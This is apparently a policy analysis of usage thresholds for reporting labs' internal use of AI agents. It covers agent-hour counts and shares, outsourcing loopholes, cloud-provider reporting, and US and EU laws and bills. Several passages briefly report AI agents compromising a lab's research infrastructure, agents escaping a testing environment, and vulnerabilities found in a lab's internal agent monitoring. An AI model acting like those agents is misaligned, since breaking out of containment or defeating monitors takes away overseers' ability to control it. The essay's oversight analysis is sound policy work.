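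The legislature could avoid relying on the lab's judgement by setting a lower notice level:

notice level = threshold ÷ 2^(notice period ÷ doubling time)

To give the government three months' notice before its use reaches a million agent-hours, a lab would have to send a warning at 500,000 if its use doubles every three months, 250,000 if it doubles every month and a half, and 125,000 if it doubles every month. Lower warning levels cause more false alarms. With the level at 125,000, a lab whose use stayed at 130,000 would have to send a warning even though it never reached a million.

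### Duties that continue after a fall

Use can also fall back below a threshold after a security incident. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments. Compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. If a reporting duty had depended on that compute, it could have lapsed when officials had the most reason to ask questions.

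A rule can prevent this by keeping a lab covered for a fixed time after it last crossed the threshold, or until its use has stayed below a second, lower threshold. If labs became covered at a million agent-hours and left coverage only after six months below 500,000, the lab in the July example would stay covered. That seems right, because its agents still worked 50% more hours after the burst than before it.

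The objection is that a single project can require a lab to file reports for months afterward. A lab that normally uses 100,000 agent-hours a month might run one project of 900,000 and then go back to its usual work. Under the exit rule, it would have to file six more monthly reports on research far below the threshold. These would cost $174,000, at $29,000 per full report, and a lab that foresaw the cost might cut the project short or split it across several months. The legislature could require a full report for the month of the crossing and only a usage figure for each month after it, so that officials could see whether usage stayed down.

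## Labs that rent compute, buy models or split their work between companies

A lab can also fall below a threshold because some of its work takes place at other companies. It may rent chips from a cloud provider, buy access to another developer's model through an API, hire contractors who use AI agents, or belong to a group of companies that divide the research between them. A threshold that covers only the lab's own hardware gives different results for these arrangements, even when the research is the same.

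### Arrangements at the large labs

AI developers often rent chips because data centres are expensive to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as examples. OpenAI has since described its policy as "partnering rather than owning", with flexible contracts across providers and hardware types, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*. Google and Meta run their own large data centres. A threshold limited to a lab's own hardware would therefore cover far more of Google's agents than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

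Purchases through an API are harder to trace from public information. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, coding agents that automate software engineering, which Chan and colleagues call a key component of AI research. A start-up that trains its own models could have a larger lab's agent write the code for its experiments. The start-up would direct the research, the larger lab would run the model, and a cloud provider might own the chips, so three companies could have records of the same work.

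Outsiders also work on labs' internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR is an independent evaluator, not a contractor, but the accounting problem is similar. If someone in Rein's position used their own organisation's agents, the agents' hours would appear in that organisation's logs, not Anthropic's.

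Alphabet, for example, is a corporate group that owns Google DeepMind, Google's consumer products and the cloud business that rents chips to Anthropic. A group may also use AI heavily for work that has little to do with AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Elon Musk's plan for Grok, the model built by his company xAI, to read every post and watch every video on the social network X, more than 100 million a day. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens a day.

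### How outsourcing changes the figures

Lab B, the fictional lab with 2,000 researchers, has 320,000 human-hours and 1,280,000 agent-hours of work a month. Suppose that it uses 100 units of compute, including 12 for its agents, and that only work done on its own hardware counts.

| What Lab B moves outside | Agent-hours that count | Agents' share of hours | Agents' share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
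| Nothing | 1,280,000 | 80% | 12% |
| 60% of all its compute | 512,000 | 62% | 12% |
| Only agent work (1,100,000 hours) | 180,000 | 36% | 1.9% |
| Only training (60 units) | 1,280,000 | 80% | 30% |

When Lab B moves 60% of all its compute, the agents' share of compute stays the same because both parts of the fraction shrink by 60%. The count also falls by 60%, which takes the lab below a threshold of a million. The agents' share of labour falls too, because the researchers' hours still count in full.

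If Lab B moves only agent work, the count and both shares fall. The labour share drops from 80% to 36%, below a 50% threshold, although the same people still direct the same agents. If it moves only training, the compute share rises from 12% to 30%, even though agents do no more work than before.

Lab B can get below the count threshold more easily than the share threshold. It has to move just over 280,000 agent-hours to fall below a million, but more than 960,000 to fall below half of all hours.

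The lab probably wouldn't do this just to avoid paperwork. At $22.50 an hour, the cost of agents in Anthropic's safety project, 280,000 hours a month would cost $6.3 million. If moving those hours raised the cost by 1%, the lab would pay an extra $63,000 a month, more than twice the $29,000 estimated earlier for a full report. A lab that wanted to keep its research secret might still move them. But the more common problem is likely to be a badly written rule that misses work labs outsource for ordinary reasons.

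The obvious remedy is to count all the hours that agents work for a lab, regardless of who owns the chips. This is easy when the lab rents chips, because it runs the agents itself and has their logs. A lab that buys a model through an API has a bill for the tokens and can usually log its own agents.

Contractors' hours are harder to include, because the lab may receive only an invoice. Suppose Lab B gives a contractor a project that takes 20,000 human hours and 300,000 agent-hours. Lab B's own count falls to 980,000 agent-hours, just below the threshold, while the agents' share of its labour falls only to 77%. Agents supply 94% of the hours on the contractor's project, but if coverage depends on training compute, a contractor that trains no models would be exempt. The legislature could require the lab to obtain the hours from its contractors and add them to its own.

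Thresholds set in money have a similar gap. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on research compute, including $20 million for agents, and $40 million on everything else. Its capital share is 60%. If it instead pays a contractor $20 million to do the agents' work, it records $40 million for compute and $60 million for other costs, and its capital share falls to 40%. The share could also fall if the lab's accountants class an API bill as a software subscription.

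### Splitting and merging companies

A group can get under an absolute threshold by splitting its AI use among its companies, but getting under a proportional threshold this way is harder. If Lab B split into four equal companies, each would have 320,000 agent-hours, far below the threshold of a million, but each would still have a share of 80%.

However a lab splits its work between companies, at least one company's agent share must be at or above the group's, because the group's share is the average of the companies' shares, weighted by their hours. For example, if Lab B put all its agents in a company with 20 employees and everyone else in another, the agents' share at the small company would be over 99%. The small company would then have to report under a share threshold unless the coverage test exempted it, perhaps because it had no revenue and trained no models.

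Merging companies has the opposite effect. Suppose the 1,000 people in a research unit work 160,000 hours a month and the unit uses 1,440,000 agent-hours, a share of 90%. The rest of the company has 50,000 employees, who work 8 million hours a month and use 2 million agent-hours. Agents then supply about 30% of the hours across the whole company, so a 50% threshold misses the research unit. The company's total of 3.44 million agent-hours is above a threshold of one million, but it would be above it even without the research unit, so you can't tell from the count that the unit exists.

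Google's percentage for all new code has this weakness. OpenAI avoids it by publishing its ratio for the research organisation alone. A legislature could apply a share threshold to each research unit and a count threshold to the whole corporate group. For the count, it would add affiliates together, as some AI laws already do for revenue. It would also have to define a research unit, or a company could dilute the share by moving product engineers into the unit.

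### Which outsourced work counts as internal use

Definitions of internal use can also leave out work done by outside companies or models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* uses the same exclusive-use definition as Stix and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues' task-based definition covers models "deployed within labs to conduct privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure.

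| Work | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research with the lab's unreleased model, on rented chips | covered | covered |
| Research with the lab's own public model | not covered | covered |
| Research with another developer's public model | not covered | covered |
| A contractor's research, at its own offices and with its own agents | not covered | not covered |
| Moderating posts with the lab's unreleased model | covered | not covered |

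The table follows the plain wording of the two definitions. Charnock and colleagues' definition doesn't require the lab to have built the model, so it appears to include a model bought through an API. It does require deployment "within labs", which seems to exclude a contractor working elsewhere. Stix and colleagues mention that companies can use off-the-shelf AI internally, but set this aside because such systems are usually too limited to pose severe risks. That reasoning was more convincing in April 2025 than it is now, when labs sell agents that can write much of the code for AI research.

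Charnock and colleagues argue that for most concerns it doesn't matter whether the public can also use a model. Outsiders still want to know how much autonomy the model has inside the lab and what controls prevent accidents. The researchers prefer the term "unreleased model" for one that only its developer can use. Such models pose a separate problem because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what they can do and how much harm would follow if somebody stole them.

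The exclusive-use definition covers more if "system" means more than the model. Stix and colleagues include prompts and databases in an AI system, so a public model with a private prompt and access to a lab's code might count as a separate system that only the lab can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* seems to take this view, since its examples include Claude Code and Grok, which the public can also use. On this reading, releasing the underlying model wouldn't by itself take a lab's own use out of the definition.

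The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, sharing an unreleased model with a contractor might count as external deployment, even if the contractor used it only for the lab's research.

A usage threshold could avoid most of these gaps by covering all AI research that agents do on a lab's behalf, regardless of who built the model or employs the people directing the research. But two companies might then report the same hours. For instance, a start-up and its contractor could both count one project, so the reports would need to identify shared work.

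### Reports from cloud providers

A regulator could also collect usage figures from the companies that own the chips. But if Lab B spread its 1,280,000 agent-hours evenly over three cloud providers, each would host about 427,000, and none would see a million. The providers couldn't calculate the agents' share of labour either, because they don't know how many hours the lab's staff work.

Heim and colleagues examined what providers know about their customers.

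| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | yes, but customers can falsify much of it | who the customer is |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | yes, and it is very hard to falsify | how much compute the customer uses |
| Power use and network traffic | yes | whether a large job is probably training or inference |
| How heavily each chip is working | some providers collect it | the same, in more detail |
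| Code, data and model settings | providers don't currently collect it | what the job actually does |

A provider can therefore measure a lab's compute and probably separate large training runs from inference. It can't tell which model is running without looking at confidential code or data. It would also struggle to separate use by the lab's researchers from use by the lab's customers, since both are inference and can involve the same model. Heim and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could eventually let a provider's customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest, but this needs more development. The provider's customers can also disguise some jobs, though this would probably reduce performance.

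Converting a provider's figures into agent-hours is also difficult. If eight chips can serve 50 agents at once, 427,000 agent-hours appear on the bill as about 68,000 chip-hours. If a smaller model lets the same chips serve 500 agents, they appear as about 6,800. The regulator would need to know which model the lab was running, and the provider doesn't have that information.

Model access bought through an API would need separate treatment. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models, though they think similar methods could work for those companies. A developer that sells its model through an API knows which model ran and how many tokens it used. But if that developer rents its chips, the cloud provider sees only the developer's account and would attribute the customer's research to the developer.

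To add up a lab's use, the regulator would need each provider to report customers at a much lower threshold than the lab's own. If providers reported every customer with more than 100,000 agent-hours a month, Lab B would have to split its use between 13 providers to stay out of their reports. The providers would also have to use the same period, unit and customer identifier, and resellers would have to pass on the names of the companies they supply.

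Ownership complicates matters further, because a lab can open accounts through several companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) draws on rules that require banks to establish who their customers are. It cites a definition of a beneficial owner as an individual who controls at least 25% of a company or otherwise has substantial control over it. It also suggests that providers share information with each other to detect evasion. Regulators of labs would need to identify parent companies as well as individuals. Sharing information is awkward when providers compete with their customers, as Google does with Anthropic.

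Provider reports seem more useful for checking labs' figures than for replacing them. A lab might misclassify its agents' hours, but it can't easily change how many chip-hours its provider billed. Companies that own their chips have no outside provider to check against, so Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies compute to itself.

### US proposals for cloud and cluster reporting

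The United States has proposed parts of such a system but has never completed one. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department invited comments that September, but no rule followed over the next two years (Mayer Brown, 2024). President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign resellers. It also allowed the department to demand a report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

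The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 to carry out both orders. It covered only foreign customers, so it would have revealed nothing about most American labs' use of American clouds. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record-keeping to domestic customers who use enough compute to train frontier models.

A second proposal, in September 2024, did cover American companies. It came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. Every quarter, developers would have reported any training runs of more than 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. Companies would also have reported computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, with connections of at least 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing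 Clusters* (2024). At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

The cluster threshold suited training, in which thousands of chips exchange data continuously. Agents can run on small, separate groups of chips, so a lab could have run many agents without having a reportable cluster. The reports would also have covered a cluster's capacity, not how much of it agents were using.

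Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the directive behind the cluster proposal. His own 2021 order on foreign cloud customers remained. AGORA, an archive of AI policy, lists both rules as proposals that the government has not finalised, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The entries rely on copies of the texts from November 2024 and March 2025.

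Since then the government has focused on keeping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). At the time, BIS did not treat cloud services as exports. The research institute IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

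BIS then acted through its chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS had stopped enforcing that May. BIS kept some parts, including a licence exception for manufacturing.

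The November rule has two features that a usage threshold would need. It looks at the customer's ultimate parent company, and it adds up the processing power of data centres that operate as a linked system. But two unlinked data centres that each provide 8 million units to the same Chinese group would both stay below the threshold. The rule also measures available processing power, not agents' work, and doesn't require reports on American labs' internal use.

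### OpenAI's shift between models in August 2026

A lab can also move work between its own models if a rule covers only some of them. In August, after OpenAI had required Astra to run in higher-security research environments, other models took up about 85% of the compute that Astra-class models lost. This is some evidence of how readily work can shift.

OpenAI analysed reinforcement learning workloads from before and after the restriction. Its percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips in those workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of chips fell by only about 2%. The compute counted towards a threshold that covered only Astra-class models would therefore have dropped steeply. OpenAI also cites anecdotal reports of researchers moving compute from the restricted work to other uses.

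This was a response to a security rule that limited where researchers could run Astra, so they had a practical reason to use the chips for something else. A reporting threshold would give them much less reason to switch, because they could continue the same work as long as the lab filed a notice. The chips also stayed inside OpenAI, so the episode isn't evidence that labs would move work to contractors or affiliates.

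The week before the restriction was also unusual, because most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements after the July security incident. So the fall in Astra's compute doesn't measure a move away from ordinary research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that OpenAI wanted its restriction to work. A lab trying to avoid a rule might move more of its work, particularly if a slightly weaker model could do the same research.

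## Combined tests in AI laws and in proposals for usage reporting

No AI law or published proposal appears to set a numerical threshold for internal use, whether as a share or as a count. Legislatures have instead selected companies by training compute, revenue and, in one recent bill, spending on AI development, and require those companies to report on the risks of using their own models. A usage threshold added to these rules would apply only to the companies already covered, however heavily other labs use AI.

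### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. To be a "large frontier developer", the company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, directly or through intermediaries, so a conglomerate can't avoid the upper tier by putting its lab in a subsidiary with no revenue.

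Most of SB 53's duties on internal use apply to large developers. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers how it reviews those risks before deciding to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". This is the closest the law comes to a usage threshold, but it doesn't define "extensively", so each lab can set its own level. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A lab could comply with the law without stating how many agents it runs.

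New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a federal draft and finds that they define frontier models and large developers in much the same way. They differ more in what companies must do. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their ownership filings up to date, and Illinois adds independent third-party audits. SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of that comparison, but a July summary of a federal bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists it among state statutes.

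A test based on the previous calendar year can be slow. If a lab's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million at the end of March, the lab doesn't enter California's upper tier until January 2028. OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work doubled about every three and a half months this autumn. At that rate, the lab's ratio would grow about sixfold in those nine months.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test and relies mainly on a threshold of 10^25 training operations. As adopted in 2024, it gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model crosses this threshold, or once the company knows that it will, so the Act already contains a form of advance notice. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business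 users in the EU have access to it. This is a form of count threshold, but it doesn't include the company's own researchers.

Most of the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, so they fit internal use poorly. A recital (part of the explanatory preamble) exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab that kept its best model for research might rely on this exemption, although research that leads to the next product is arguably essential to that product. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers internal use through its plans and risk reports. However, a lab's monthly agent-hours wouldn't trigger those plans or reports.

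### US federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft kept the 10^26 threshold but counted a company as a basic frontier developer only if it also had more than $50 million in gross revenue, a condition that none of the state laws include. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the figure for large developers was $500 million in the previous calendar year.

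A lab that had raised $3 billion from investors, trained a model above the compute line and sold nothing would therefore have had no duties under either tier. Such a lab may also use its models more heavily on its own research than a lab with customers. The draft could also have removed state duties, since it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this language could have displaced all three state laws.

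Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced the oversight provisions separately in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three tiers.

| Tier | Coverage test | Main duties on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | trained or began training a model above 10^26 operations | report critical safety incidents, stating whether internal use was involved |
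| Large | also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | the above, plus a risk framework, a yearly audit and a quarterly summary of internal-use risks |
| Very large | also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The revenue and spending tests cover the preceding 36 months, include affiliates and apply again on the first day of each month. The outside organisation must report at least every six months, and its assessment must cover internal use as well as public release. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

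The rich lab without revenue now falls into the base tier, but this reveals little about its internal use. A developer in this tier publishes a transparency report when it deploys a model, and the FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making the model available to third parties. A lab that used its models only for its own research would have to report critical incidents to the government but would not have to file regular reports. The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so the lab would stay in the base tier even if it spent $10 billion. Requiring either one instead of both would move it into an upper tier. This would add few unsuitable companies, because every company in the upper tiers must already have trained a model above the compute threshold.

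The definition of spending suits labs that outsource their work, because it covers amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company's accountants classify them. A contractor's invoice or an API bill for research would count, as would spending on the lab's own chips. The definition of affiliates is less carefully drafted. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but, unlike California's definition, doesn't mention direct control. A parent company that directly owned its lab might argue that the two aren't affiliates, although the drafters almost certainly didn't intend that.

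The three-year window avoids the wait for a new calendar year, but it favours fast-growing labs. A lab with steady spending reaches $1 billion over 36 months at about $333 million a year. A lab that quadruples its spending every year reaches it only when it spends about $760 million in the latest year, because the two earlier years add little.

Officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even though more efficient algorithms and hardware can be a reason to lower a compute threshold. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of these efficiency gains and other factors. Under the earlier draft, officials would instead have recommended each year from 2028 whether to update key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

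LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending after its referral to House committees on 23 July. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer texts: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model's release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

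The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the amount of automation. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. An input limit could be a count, such as a maximum number of agent-hours, and an oversight requirement could be a share, such as a minimum proportion of changes that people review. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and OpenAI's ratio would rise about 35-fold in that time if it kept growing at its autumn rate.

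### How a spending test treats the four labs

A spending test includes the cost of agents, though it doesn't measure internal use. The next table applies the July bill's figures to the four fictional labs, using $22.50 per agent-hour and $350,000 a year per researcher. It leaves out spending on training and experiments, and assumes each lab has enough revenue and has trained a model above the compute threshold.

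| Lab | Agents over 36 months ($ million) | Researchers' pay ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Spending tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 31.5 | 66.5 | base |
| B | 1,037 | 2,100 | 3,137 | large |
| C | 1,620 | 21,000 | 22,620 | very large |
| D | 16 | 210 | 226 | base |

Labs B and C, which are in the upper tiers, are also the only two that exceed a count threshold of a million agent-hours a month. The two tests select the same labs because the spending test also uses an absolute amount, and large labs spend more on everything. If a legislature required reports only from large developers whose agents supplied more than half of all hours, only Lab B would have to file. Lab A's share is higher, but it would not meet the coverage test.

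The size of a lab's training runs could change these results. If Lab D spent $800 million on a training run, it would enter the large tier even if its AI use stayed at 20,000 agent-hours a month. A spending test can therefore identify companies with the resources for frontier research, but it can't replace measuring how much they use AI.

### Proposals to measure automation

The most specific bill on measurement is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August 2026. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It also cites the escape of AI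 agents from a testing environment that summer, which no federal agency had been in a position to foresee.

The bill would set conditions on the agreements under which developers let the government test a model before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose three things on request. PolicyRisk's *HR10180* (2026) lists them as a metric the developer already tracks for its use of AI in building the system, an estimate of how much of that use happened without human review, and the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to carry out AI research autonomously.

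The bill sets no level of use that triggers disclosure, and it lets the developer choose between a share and a count. OpenAI could report its ratio of workdays, and Anthropic its share of merged code. The government would get figures sooner than if it first had to define a standard unit, but it couldn't compare labs. The duty covers only a metric the lab already keeps, so a lab could also avoid that part of the duty by keeping none. Google already regards its best-known percentage as meaningless. The estimate of work done without human review is more promising, because it bears directly on human control and every lab would have to make one. But two labs could mean different things by "review", such as an engineer reading every line or approving a summary.

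OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation depends on measurements of recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that there are not yet metrics for this, methods for the severe-risk evaluations, or a certified profession of assessors, and that the blueprint gives single sentences to work that would take several years. The objection has weakened somewhat since June, because OpenAI published its ratio of agent work to human work in September, which provides at least one usable, if preliminary, measure. The blueprint's metrics could still turn out to be shares, counts or something else.

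Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework is meant to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. A government could require such disclosures from every developer the law covers without first deciding what level of AI use is excessive.

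### Combining a share and a count

A legislature that wanted a usage threshold could combine the two kinds. It could require a report from labs that exceed either a share or a count, or only from labs that exceed both. It could also use a share threshold with a floor, a minimum number of agent-hours below which no report is required. The table applies these rules to the four labs and to a software firm where 30 programmers each keep two agents busy during working hours. The firm uses 9,600 agent-hours a month, which is 67% of its total hours.

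| Rule | Labs that report | Does the software firm report? |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 50% | A, B | yes |
| Count above 1,000,000 | B, C | no |
| Either | A, B, C | yes |
| Both | B | no |
| Share above 50%, floor of 100,000 | B | no |
| Share above 50%, floor of 40,000 | A, B | no |
| Count above 1,000,000, or share above 50% with a floor of 40,000 | A, B, C | no |

The "either" rule fits a government that worries about both weak human control and the volume of AI research, since each can occur without the other. Lab A has few people per agent, while Lab C has an enormous amount of automated research. The "both" rule misses both labs. It makes sense only if the government thinks neither problem matters much alone, or if its staff can handle very few reports.

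The choice between "either" and "both" also affects when a lab must report. A lab with 2,000 researchers, like Lab B, whose agent-hours start low and double every three months would pass the share threshold at 320,000 agent-hours and the count threshold almost five months later. An "either" test would require a report at the earlier date, and a "both" test at the later one. For a lab with 30 researchers, like Lab A, the gap would be about 23 months.

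Labs can escape a "both" test more easily than an "either" test, because they only have to get below one of the two thresholds. If work at other companies doesn't count, Lab B can escape "both" by moving just over 280,000 agent-hours to a contractor. If the rule defines the total loosely, Lab B can instead add the hours of 6,000 employees from outside research to that total. Under "either", it would have to move about 960,000 agent-hours, or move 280,000 and add the hours of about 4,250 employees.

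A floor is a less drastic way to remove very small users. The "both" rule is a share threshold with a floor of a million agent-hours a month. A floor of 100,000 gives the same result for the four labs, but it would also cover a lab with 100 researchers and 200,000 agent-hours a month, where agents supply 93% of the hours. A floor of 40,000 equals about 56 agents running around the clock, and it excludes any firm with fewer than 125 programmers who use two agents each. Larger software firms would still have to report unless the rule counted only AI research.

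A floor gives a small lab an easy way to avoid reporting. With no floor, Lab A would have to cut its agents' hours by 89% to bring them down to half of its total. With a floor of 40,000, it can stop reporting by cutting them about 7%, from 43,200, even though agents would still supply 89% of its hours. A lower floor would require a larger cut. Since the floor is itself a count, it also goes out of date as agents improve.

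The last rule in the table performs best on these examples because it keeps the count threshold for large labs and applies the floor only to the share. Its results still depend on how it counts agent-hours. If agents were idle for 80% of their recorded hours and the rule counted only active time, Labs B and C would drop below both thresholds, as before. Lab A, with 8,640 active agent-hours, would now fall below the floor, so none of the four labs would report. A legislature that chose how to combine the thresholds but left the treatment of idle time to a later regulation could end up with a rule that covers no labs.

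A formula could replace the separate lines:

score = (share ÷ 50%) + (agent-hours ÷ 1,000,000)

Lab A scores 1.84, Lab B 2.88, Lab C 2.77 and Lab D 0.79, while the software firm scores 1.34. A threshold of 1.5 would cover Labs A, B and C but not Lab D or the firm. It would also cover a lab with a share of 45% and 900,000 agent-hours, which scores 1.8 but is under both separate thresholds. The drawback is that the score has no natural meaning. A company can easily understand a limit of half its research hours, but a score of 1.5 depends on treating 10 percentage points of share as equal to 200,000 agent-hours, and nobody has evidence for that equivalence.

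### Reporting without a threshold

The legislature could also drop the usage threshold and have every covered lab regularly report both its agent-hours and their share of all hours. These two figures also give the human hours:

human hours = agent-hours × (1 − share) ÷ share

For Lab B, that is 1,280,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 320,000. The government could then apply any of the rules above itself and compare how many labs different thresholds would cover. It could also calculate growth rates without a separate growth trigger.

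This would cost less than it sounds, because even a lab below a threshold has to do most of the counting to find out whether it has crossed it. If preparing the two figures took two days a month, each return would cost about $2,800, at the salary used to estimate the $29,000 cost of a full report. Twenty labs would together spend about $660,000 a year, compared with almost $7 million if they all filed full reports every month. The government would receive 240 returns a year, each with two numbers, which even a small office could handle.

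The extra information would matter most for labs below the threshold. If Lab D's use doubled every three months, monthly figures would show the growth from the start, 17 months before a count threshold of a million would. Monthly figures would also give officials the data on smaller labs needed to revise a threshold, and labs would no longer have a reason to keep their use just below one. Outside auditors could check for understated figures. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

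Confidentiality is the strongest objection to monthly reporting. A notice that a lab has passed a million agent-hours reveals one fact, whereas a monthly series shows how large its research staff is, how fast it is automating and perhaps when it gave its researchers a new model. Competitors and foreign governments would want this information. The FRONTIER Act would restrict risk reports to officials with a specific need to know, but it would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive them, so usage figures sent the same way could reach dozens of offices.

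Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report confidentially and that the public see only industry-wide aggregates. Under the July bill, officials would similarly give Congress a yearly report on safety incidents, with the information combined and anonymized. Usage figures would be harder to disguise because few labs would report, and one or two might account for most of the total.

The four fictional labs together use 3,343,200 agent-hours a month. If the government published that total, Lab C could subtract its own 2 million and get a very good estimate of the use of its closest rival, Lab B, which accounts for 95% of the remaining 1,343,200. Statistical agencies often withhold totals that one or two companies dominate, but here that could mean publishing nothing. Rounding the figures or delaying them by several months would protect the labs better, though it would also make the numbers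 less useful to everyone else.

Aggregates can also mislead the public. Agents supply 80% or more of the hours at two of the four labs, but only 48% across all four, because Lab C's 3.2 million human hours lower the combined share. Someone who saw only the combined figure could conclude that people still do most of the work in the industry. The government could publish the number of labs in each range, such as two below 50% and two at or above 80%, without naming them, but with only four labs, outsiders could probably guess which was which.

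Regular reporting also has no trigger that requires someone to act. Monthly figures can rise for a year without any one month seeming like the time to intervene, and an official who ignores them has broken no rule. Crossing a threshold can start a legal process, such as a full account of the lab's safeguards within 30 days, followed by a meeting. The two approaches could be combined by having covered labs send the two figures every month and requiring the longer report from any lab that crosses a threshold.

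The July bill already requires large developers to send a summary of risks from internal use at least every three months, unless they agree on another schedule with the government. Adding two numbers to that summary would be a small amendment, though labs' use of AI can change a great deal in a quarter. Requests like those in the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be even less burdensome, but officials would have to know when to make them.

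Regular reporting gives no information about labs that fall outside the coverage test. Lab A spends too little to be a large developer under the July bill, so a duty limited to that tier would never reveal that agents do 90% of its work. Extending a yearly return to the base tier would cost Lab A about $2,800. But Lab A would have to file only if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a lab of 30 people could probably do a lot of automated research with a model trained by someone else.
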